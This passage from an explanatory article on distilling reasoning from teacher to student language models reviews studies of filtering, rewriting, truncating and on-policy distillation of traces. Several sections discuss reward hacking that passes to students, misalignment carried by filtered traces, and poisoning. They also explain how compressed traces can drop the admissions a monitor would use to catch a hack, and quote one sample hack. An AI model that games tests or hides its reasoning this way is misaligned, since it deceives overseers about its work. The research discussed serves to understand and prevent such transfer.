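The filter may also have skewed which problems ended up in the training set. Honest solutions are easier to find for problems that are hard to hack, so the set could contain an unusual number of traces in which the model talks about the tests but doesn't exploit them. Sampling ten solutions per problem reduces this bias, because even an easily hacked problem usually gets at least one honest attempt.

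Azarbal and colleagues also trained three other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. When the instruction was removed, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1. The two GPT-4.1 models already hacked at high rates, so the honest endings may have affected them more than the mentions of tests did. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. The researchers infer that the effect does not come purely from a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini can pick up.

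The experiment did not include a student trained on the programs alone. Testing one would show whether the increase in hacking came from the reasoning or from something in the code. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this comparison would be valuable, along with one that rewrote the reasoning. They saw the same effect in a version where the model chose between two finished programs.

All four models came from one developer, so the result does not show transfer between companies. The changed prompt also makes the experiment differ from ordinary distillation, in which the teacher and student usually receive the same question. The researchers doubt that this mechanism explains why current frontier models hack.

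The honest solutions in *Countdown-Code* are consistent with this. o4-mini wrote them without any encouragement to cheat, and training on them did not lead Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to hack. Honest solutions seem safe to train on when the teacher had no reason to think about cheating. The risk arises when a developer prompts the teacher to aim for a high score and then deletes that prompt from the traces.

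### A misaligned teacher's mathematics

Subliminal learning is a harder case for filtering, because the traces may contain nothing suspicious. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned, meaning it gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. This teacher then wrote step-by-step reasoning for school-level mathematics problems. The researchers used an outcome filter to remove traces with wrong answers and a content filter to remove traces that a judge model considered misaligned. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest.

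The student gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions unrelated to mathematics, while students of ordinary teachers hardly ever did. The student picked up the trait even though both filters had worked as intended.

However, the teacher and student were the same underlying model. Cloud and colleagues tested transfer between different models only with number sequences, and it largely disappeared. The mathematics result therefore shows that filtered reasoning can pass misalignment to a student built on the same model as the teacher, but not whether a Qwen or Llama student would have acquired it. Blank and colleagues also removed every visible reference to the trait from their data, but they used the same model as teacher and student, either Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-3-4B.

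The training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adapters. It notes that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. So outsiders cannot tell whether the GPT-4.1 result depends on such an adapter.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that students of misaligned teachers became more misaligned, but less so than their teachers. Transfer in the other direction was more complete. When the researchers trained a misaligned model with the original model as teacher, its alignment returned almost to the original level. They suggest that the models' earlier safety training made good behaviour easier to restore than to remove.

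Two results already described extend the concern to other model families. Tang and Yen's student models differed in their willingness to risk harm even though every training answer was correct, and phantom transfer persisted despite filters designed to catch the trait.

### The traces a filter misses

When a habit is visible, a content filter can remove most of the examples, but few filters catch everything. The *Countdown-Code* data shows how many might remain. If 1.2% of 15,600 traces are hacks, there are

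$$0.012 \times 15{,}600 \approx 187$$

A filter that catches 90% of the hacks leaves about 19, or 0.12% of the data. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the honest traces, it discards about 154 of them along with 168 hacks, so nearly half of the traces it removes are honest.

Nobody has trained the number-game students on just 19 hacks. Khalifa and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only with all of the hacks and with none, so training on 19 could produce anything from hardly any hacking to almost constant hacking.

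Their experiment on smaller models, with 5%, 10% or 20% hacks, suggests that the share of hacks matters. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both models reached roughly 45 to 52%.

Khalifa and colleagues attribute this to the share of hacks, since the size of the data set never changed. But the number of hacks rose together with the share, from 100 to 200 to 400, so either could explain the result in this experiment. A developer who cannot find every bad trace could add honest examples, but this would weaken the effect of the remaining hacks only if the share is what matters.

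The evidence conflicts on whether the number of hacks in the training data or their share matters more. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less when trained on the full data set, which contained more hacks but a smaller share of them, and this suggests that the share matters more. Khalifa and colleagues contrast their results with those of Souly and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a fixed number of poisoned examples was enough whatever the size of the data set. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their own models need a higher concentration because they are much smaller.

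Later reinforcement learning could also undo much of the filter's work. In the simplified calculation given earlier, each round multiplies the odds of hacking by $1/a$, where $a$ is the probability that an honest attempt passes. Suppose the student starts out hacking as often as its training data does. The number of rounds $n$ before hacks make up half of all attempts is then

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1-h}{h}\right)}{\ln(1/a)}$$

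where $h$ is the starting share, and any fraction rounds up to a whole round.

| Honest attempts that pass | Rounds from 1.2% hacks | Rounds from 0.12% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9 | 14 |
| 90% | 42 | 64 |

On these assumptions, removing 90% of the hacks makes the takeover take about 50% longer but does not prevent it. At 256 attempts per step, a hack with a probability of 0.12% would still appear about once every three steps, so training would still have hacks to reward. The calculation could be too pessimistic, because a student may learn nothing from 19 scattered examples and so start with a hack rate close to zero.

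A content filter catches hacks that the teacher describes openly but misses those that the teacher excuses or never mentions, so a larger proportion of the remaining 19 hacks would be disguised. If a student trained on those 19 did learn to hack, its reasoning might be harder to monitor than that of a student trained on all 187.

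## Rewriting the traces and training the student further

A filter can only select from the traces the teacher wrote. If 98 of a teacher's 100 traces contain needless checks, filtering them out leaves two examples, probably for the easiest questions. Rewriting the traces keeps all 100 questions. The Swedish medical study, for example, rewrote its traces' English reasoning in Swedish.

Rewriting can also remove something the student needs. A shortened trace for the pen problem might run:

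> Four packs at £2 cost £8. The discount is only for orders over £8, so the price is £8.

This is correct, but it leaves out the wrong price of £7.20 and the check that exposed it, so a student trained on it gets no example of recovering from a wrong step.

### Rewriting verified traces

*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, June 2026) tested rewriting on a large scale. Two teachers, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered questions in medicine, mathematics, science and common sense. The team kept only traces with correct answers, about 280,000 from each teacher. Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B then each wrote a shorter version of every trace, prompted to preserve the essential steps, the key insights and the final answer. Llama cut the Qwen teacher's traces to 14% of their length and gpt-oss-120b's to 21%. Ministral cut them to 9% and 15%, respectively.

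The team trained four students on the original and rewritten traces. The table compares the results of training on the originals and on Llama's versions when training adjusted all the student's weights. Length is the median number of characters in the student's reasoning.

| Teacher | Student | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: rewritten | Length: original | Length: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
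| Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2% | 48.1% | 8,791 | 1,080 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6% | 83.4% | 4,180 | 1,004 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 66.5% | 7,783 | 1,051 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 81.5% | 76.9% | 6,539 | 1,046 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.7% | 51.9% | 3,696 | 997 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6% | 83.0% | 2,459 | 831 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4% | 66.9% | 3,263 | 914 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 84.4% | 77.6% | 2,649 | 877 |

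Rewriting the traces shortened every student's reasoning and lowered every student's accuracy by 3 to 9 points. It also made training two to eight times as fast. Students trained on Ministral's rewrites had even shorter reasoning and were usually slightly less accurate.

Llama's rewrites of the Qwen teacher's traces averaged 1,008 characters. After training on them, all four students, which came from three model families, produced traces within 8% of that length. The starting models, teacher and questions stayed the same, so the change in the training text caused the change in the length of the students' traces.

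Belonging to the same family as the teacher did not protect a student from losing accuracy. The gpt-oss student lost 6.8 points with its own developer's teacher and 4.6 with Alibaba's. Llama-3.1-8B lost the most, 8.5 points, and Qwen3.5-9B lost the least of the larger students. Family is only one possible reason for this difference, because Llama-3.1 is also a much older model.

For the three larger students, rewriting the traces nearly erased the difference between teachers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.9 points higher when trained on gpt-oss-120b's original traces than on the Qwen teacher's, but only 0.4 points higher with the rewritten ones. These students may in effect have learned from the model that did the rewriting, whose habits could pass to them in the same way.

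Mathematics was an exception to the average result when Qwen was the teacher. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.1% on mathematics questions after training on Qwen's original traces and 70.2% after training on the rewritten ones. Griot and colleagues attribute this to the limit of 8,192 tokens per response, which the student often reached after training on the longer original traces. When the teacher was gpt-oss-120b, whose original traces were shorter, the student did better with the originals (81.2%) than with the rewritten traces (70.9%).

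For some purposes, training on a briefer teacher's traces worked better than training on the Qwen teacher's traces, whether original or rewritten. Qwen3.5-9B was equally accurate with either teacher's original traces, but it averaged 924 tokens per response with gpt-oss-120b's and 1,814 with the Qwen teacher's. The other three students became briefer and more accurate with gpt-oss-120b's traces. A developer who wants moderately shorter output can therefore switch teachers instead of rewriting traces, although rewriting shortens the output much further.

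The drawbacks of rewriting may be greater on hard problems. Two sets of multiple-choice questions, one medical and one in algebra, supplied about 90% of the traces, and the tests included no competition mathematics. A student trained on short traces may also still fail to stop. The smallest Qwen student ran to the token limit on 23.1% of questions when trained on Llama's versions of the Qwen teacher's traces, but did not do so when trained on Ministral's versions.

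The study measured only two reasoning habits, length and failure to finish, and did not cover language mixing or reward hacking. Failure to finish is a rough sign of overthinking, since it misses a student that finds the answer, keeps reasoning needlessly and then stops.

### Cutting traces short

A developer can shorten a trace without a second model by cutting off the end. To compare this with rewriting, Griot and colleagues cut each Qwen teacher trace to the length of Ministral's version and kept the final answer. The table gives the accuracy of the fully trained students, overall and on mathematics alone.

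| Student | Overall: rewritten | Overall: cut | Mathematics: rewritten | Mathematics: cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50.0% | 48.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.7% | 83.0% | 89.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 59.6% | 68.1% | 37.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.4% | 76.9% | 87.8% | 45.3% |

Cutting the traces looks competitive with rewriting them overall for the two strongest students, but in mathematics it was far worse for all four. A medical question may need only a recalled fact, which the opening lines can supply, but a calculation cut off halfway hasn't reached its answer. A student trained on cut traces learns to start a calculation, abandon it and state a result. Cutting also shortened the output less than rewriting did. Qwen3.5-9B's median reasoning was 316 tokens after training on cut traces and 148 after training on rewritten ones, although both sets of traces were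 the same length.

Shortening the training examples less severely does less damage. In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 students on the first half of each example. The students kept about 91% of the accuracy they reached with whole examples, and training took about half the time and memory. Students trained on the second half did much worse. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the traces, and larger Qwen3 models supplied token scores as extra guidance.

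The first half of a trace often restates the question and sets up the solution, while the second half contains more of the repeated checking. That would explain why so much of the second half can be cut, much as deleting a tenth of the steps at random had little effect on R1's students. But the tests measured accuracy on AIME problems, so they do not show whether the students learned to check less or were merely trained on fewer examples of how to finish.

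The effect of cutting text also depends on whether it comes before or after the answer. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) used reinforcement learning to penalise two kinds of redundancy in DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a model that others made by training R1's smallest student further. Accuracy fell mainly when the penalty shortened the reasoning before the answer, especially on AIME 2024, while removing text after the answer did little harm. Developers can therefore remove the plainest form of overthinking, which is continuing after the answer, with less risk than cutting earlier text, where a sentence that looks redundant may connect two steps.

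Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Internalization Fails*, compared three ways to shorten a student model's reasoning on competition mathematics. The student was Qwen2.5-7B and the teachers were R1 and QwQ-32B, so only the R1 results concern transfer between companies.

- **Stopping the student early.** The student trained on full traces, and the researchers cut off its reasoning after a fixed number of tokens. It compensated by writing more after the reasoning had ended, which cancelled part of the saving.
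- **Gradual shortening.** The researchers removed more and more of the teacher's trace as training went on, so that the student might learn to do the missing steps internally. This method works on simple tasks, but it brought little benefit here, where traces are long and vary widely.
- **Training on shorter text from the start.** The best choice was the explanation that the teacher writes after its reasoning, as part of its answer. At the same number of tokens, it produced more accurate students than generic summaries of the trace did.

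The teacher's closing explanation may work better than a summary because the teacher wrote it knowing how the solution turned out, for a reader who needs the argument. The rewritten traces in *Compress-Distill* resemble generic summaries, so they might not be the best short text either. The comparison also shows that counting only reasoning tokens can be misleading, because a student can keep its reasoning short and move the working into the answer. Heddaya and colleagues, who measured verbosity and accuracy, detected this only because they counted all the tokens.

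### How well a trace suits the student

Small students have not always benefited from long traces. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, February 2025) trained ten Qwen and Llama students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long solutions and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics tests for eight of the students.

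| Student | Long traces | Short traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2% | 54.3% |

In both families, students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and larger students did better with long ones. Fine-tuning changed the students' predictions most for words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so a small student could pick up the style of long reasoning while gaining less from it. Training on one long trace for every four short ones raised Qwen2.5-3B to 45.9% and Llama-3.2-3B to 35.1%, better than training on either kind alone.

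*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared students trained on R1's long traces with students trained on shorter ones from Google's Gemini. Small students repeated themselves more, and training on long traces made them do so even more. In a student with 1.5 billion weights trained on R1's traces, repetition caused over 60% of the wrong answers.

The threshold of 3 billion weights is probably out of date. In *Compress-Distill*, Qwen3.5-0.8B did best on the original long traces, though it is smaller than most of the students that struggled with long traces in 2025. It trained on almost 40 times as many examples, and because it is a 2026 model, its pretraining may already have included long reasoning.

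A trace can suit a student badly for reasons other than length. *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that small models learned mathematics worse from solutions that a stronger model had polished or written than from their own correct solutions. This held for Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek students, even though reward models, which are trained to grade answers, scored the polished solutions higher. The researchers argue that polishing changes a solution's style as well as repairing its logic, and that the difficulty of learning an unfamiliar style can outweigh the benefit of better logic.

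They tested this by having the stronger model correct the logic of the small model's solutions while keeping the small model's approach. Students trained on the corrected solutions matched or surpassed those trained on their own uncorrected ones. The stronger model's corrections were therefore useful without its style, which is close to what a developer wants when trying to transfer ability without habits. However, the test measured only accuracy, and solutions in the student's own style also preserve any bad habits it already had.

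Students already distilled from R1 show the same preference. *Hint Tuning* (2026) trained R1's Qwen students further to be more concise, and the students' own traces gave markedly better results than R1's. Distillation had evidently not made the students similar enough to R1 for its traces to suit them as well as their own.

### Letting the student reject tokens

*In Their Own Words* (2025) introduced reverse speculative decoding, which adapts a trace as the teacher generates it. The teacher proposes each token, and the student accepts it only if the token's probability under the student model reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, the student's choice replaces it, and the teacher continues from there.

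In the pen problem, suppose the student gives "Wait" a probability of 1% and "exactly" a probability of 50%, as in the earlier example, and the threshold is 2%. The student accepts "exactly" and rejects "Wait". In ordinary fine-tuning, the tokens to which the student assigns low probability change it most, and this rule removes them.

The same rule can remove a useful token, because the threshold separates familiar words from unfamiliar ones whether or not they matter to the solution. Without "Wait", the trace might go straight from £7.20 to the wrong answer, and an outcome filter would then discard it. The student must also be able to score the teacher's tokens, so the method is simplest when both models share a vocabulary.

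| Qwen3-0.6B | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.95 | |
| After training on R1's traces | 20.64 | −20.5% |
| After training on adapted traces | 27.21 | +4.9% |

These percentages are relative. The student's score fell 5.3 points with the unaltered traces and rose 1.3 points with the adapted ones, so adaptation mostly prevented a decline. R1's traces came from a set of only 1,000 questions, and the student is one of the smallest models in use.

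These scores measure accuracy. The mechanism should weaken habits foreign to the student, because the student is never trained on tokens to which it assigns very low probability. Habits already plausible under the starting model would pass the threshold.

### Scoring the student's own writing

On-policy distillation does without teacher-written traces. The student writes a response, the teacher reads it and gives a probability for each token, and training makes a token more likely if the teacher finds it more probable than the student did. For token $y_t$ of a response to question $x$, the score is

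$$A_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. If the student gave "Wait" a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 2%, the score is −1.6, and training discourages the word at that point.

The student therefore gets corrections in situations it reaches itself, including loops. But the teacher has to judge text unlike its own, which can give the student a habit the teacher does not have.

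Zhang, Miao and colleagues reported such a case in *Muted Distillation* (November 2026). They trained Qwen3.5-4B to work as an agent on tasks that take many turns, using Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as the teacher. The two tests were OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about a large archive of US Treasury bulletins, and SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the average number of tokens the model wrote per attempt.

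| Model | OfficeQA Pro | SpreadsheetBench |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 13.2%, 24,400 | 30.9%, 14,800 |
| Fine-tuned on the teacher's attempts | 30.1%, 30,700 | 49.8%, 24,800 |
| On-policy distillation | 35.0%, 36,000 | 55.5%, 19,500 |
| On-policy distillation, reasoning hidden | 37.7%, 15,600 | 60.3%, 9,100 |
| Teacher | 50.9%, 19,900 | 77.3%, 8,600 |

The teacher's outputs were shorter than the untrained student's, yet on-policy distillation made the student's outputs longer, so the student did not copy the extra length from its teacher.

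To find the cause, the researchers gave the teacher part of the student's reasoning and let it continue. The more it was given, the longer the total reasoning became. Its probability of writing "wait", "hmm", "actually" and similar words roughly doubled as it went on. Continuing an unfamiliar, half-finished argument apparently makes the teacher more likely to write these words, and its scores then reward the student for writing them. Most of the added tokens were ones that the two models already agreed on, which grew from 157 to 271 per turn. Their scores are close to zero, so training does not discourage them.

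The remedy in the fourth row hides the student's reasoning from the teacher, which scores only the visible explanation and command that follow it. The final OfficeQA Pro students averaged 98 tokens of reasoning per turn with this method and 540 with the standard one. Their visible explanations grew from 6 tokens to 267, so some of the reduction is text that moved from the reasoning into the explanations.

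Larger students benefited less consistently. On SpreadsheetBench, hiding the reasoning also made the 9B and 27B students more accurate and their responses shorter. On OfficeQA Pro, however, it left the 9B student at 35.3% accuracy by the end of training, compared with 38.9% under the standard method, and the 27B student at 42.7%, compared with 46.6%. The 27B student also used no fewer tokens. The teacher and students all belong to the Qwen3.5 family, and a student's reasoning might differ even more from that of a teacher from another company.

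Another method keeps the reasoning visible and changes the question put to the teacher. In July 2026, Ruan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation*, had the teacher score every token twice, once with a prompt asking for light thinking and once with a prompt asking for heavy thinking. The score is the difference:

$$A_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid \text{light}, x, y_{<t}) - \log p_T(y_t \mid \text{heavy}, x, y_{<t})$$

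Suppose the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 2% with the light prompt and 20% with the heavy one. The score is −2.3, so the student becomes less likely to write it. A word that states the result might get 30% and 10%, for a score of +1.1. The training doesn't penalize length itself or reward correct answers.

The team tested this on nine sets of questions about images. The table gives average accuracy and tokens per response for two pairs of models.

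| Teacher | Student | Before training | Standard on-policy distillation | Contrasting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-2B | 52.9%, 2,120 | 53.5%, 2,230 | 57.0%, 910 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-2B | 56.5%, 2,840 | 56.6%, 3,670 | 60.2%, 1,930 |

Standard on-policy distillation lengthened the responses here as well, by 5% and 29%, so the effect also occurs outside agents. Contrasting prompts shortened them by 57% and 32% and raised average accuracy, though Qwen3-VL-2B lost up to two points on two tests where its answers were already short. The method also works with a frozen copy of the student in place of the teacher. A model's own predictions can evidently be used to identify its unnecessary deliberation if the prompts draw out the contrast, so the training need not introduce another model's habits. All the main experiments used Alibaba's models, and the habit they measured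 was verbosity.

### A teacher that is too brief

A teacher can also be too concise to teach well. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a teacher's scores with reinforcement learning. The student, Qwen3-4B, attempted each problem eight times. The method gave more of the credit to tokens the teacher preferred in successful attempts, and did not use the teacher's scores in failed ones.

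The researchers used two versions of Qwen3-8B as teachers, one of which had trained with a penalty for length.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's average length | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.98% | 5,036 tokens | 58.96% |
| With length penalty | 58.92% | 4,356 tokens | 56.88% |

The teachers were equally accurate, and the second wrote only 14% less, but its student scored two points lower. Reinforcement learning without any teacher reached 57.40%, slightly better than with the briefer teacher. Wang and colleagues suggest that the briefer teacher favoured shortcuts a smaller model could not follow, and so suppressed steps the student needed. The evidence comes from one pair of related teachers, and the student learned from scores on its own attempts, not from copied traces.

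Contrasting prompts shortened reasoning far more without this loss. The untrained image models were wordy for their accuracy, so there may have been more to cut. They also learned from differences between two instructions, while Qwen3-4B learned from the preferences of a teacher whose reasoning had been compressed.

The same study offers some evidence on how the fit between teacher and student affects on-policy distillation. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached 35.3% with Qwen3-8B as teacher, below the 36.9% it reached with reinforcement learning alone. With a 7B Nemotron reasoning model from Nvidia as teacher, it reached 38.8%, although the two teachers were about equally accurate. Wang and colleagues call the pairing with Qwen3-8B cross-family because student and teacher reason so differently, but the pretrained weights of both models come from Alibaba, though from different generations.

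### Admissions that rewriting can remove

Shortening a trace may make it less faithful to how the model reached its answer, and the main studies of rewriting and on-policy distillation did not test for this. Griot and colleagues report that a judge model rated 98% of the rewritten traces "faithful", but only in the sense that the new trace agrees with the old one. If a teacher took its answer from a hint and invented a derivation, an accurate summary of that derivation would still be rated faithful.

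Heddaya and colleagues got their best results with the teacher's closing explanation, but a student trained only on that text may see fewer admissions of hint use. Young's tests suggest that R1 and QwQ-32B sometimes mention a planted hint in the trace but not in the answer. The online outlet NeuronFeed describes an experiment in which misleading hints appeared in compressed reasoning 7 to 35 percentage points less often but swayed the answers almost as much. That experiment used length penalties, not distillation from another model.

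None of the main studies measured reward hacking either, and rewriting could affect it in both directions. In the days-in-a-month example, the open hack begins by noting that the tests cover only January and February. A rewriter told to keep the essential steps could drop that remark and keep the rest:

> Return 31 for January and 28 for the other months.

The program still passes the tests, but the text no longer explains why it was written that way. A student would learn the hack without the admission that might have let a monitor catch it, and later reinforcement learning could still make the hack common.

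Rewriting might help with the trace that considers the hack and rejects it. A shorter version could list the twelve months and add the leap-year rule without mentioning that a cheat would pass. Azarbal and colleagues suspected that remarks of that kind made their students hack more.
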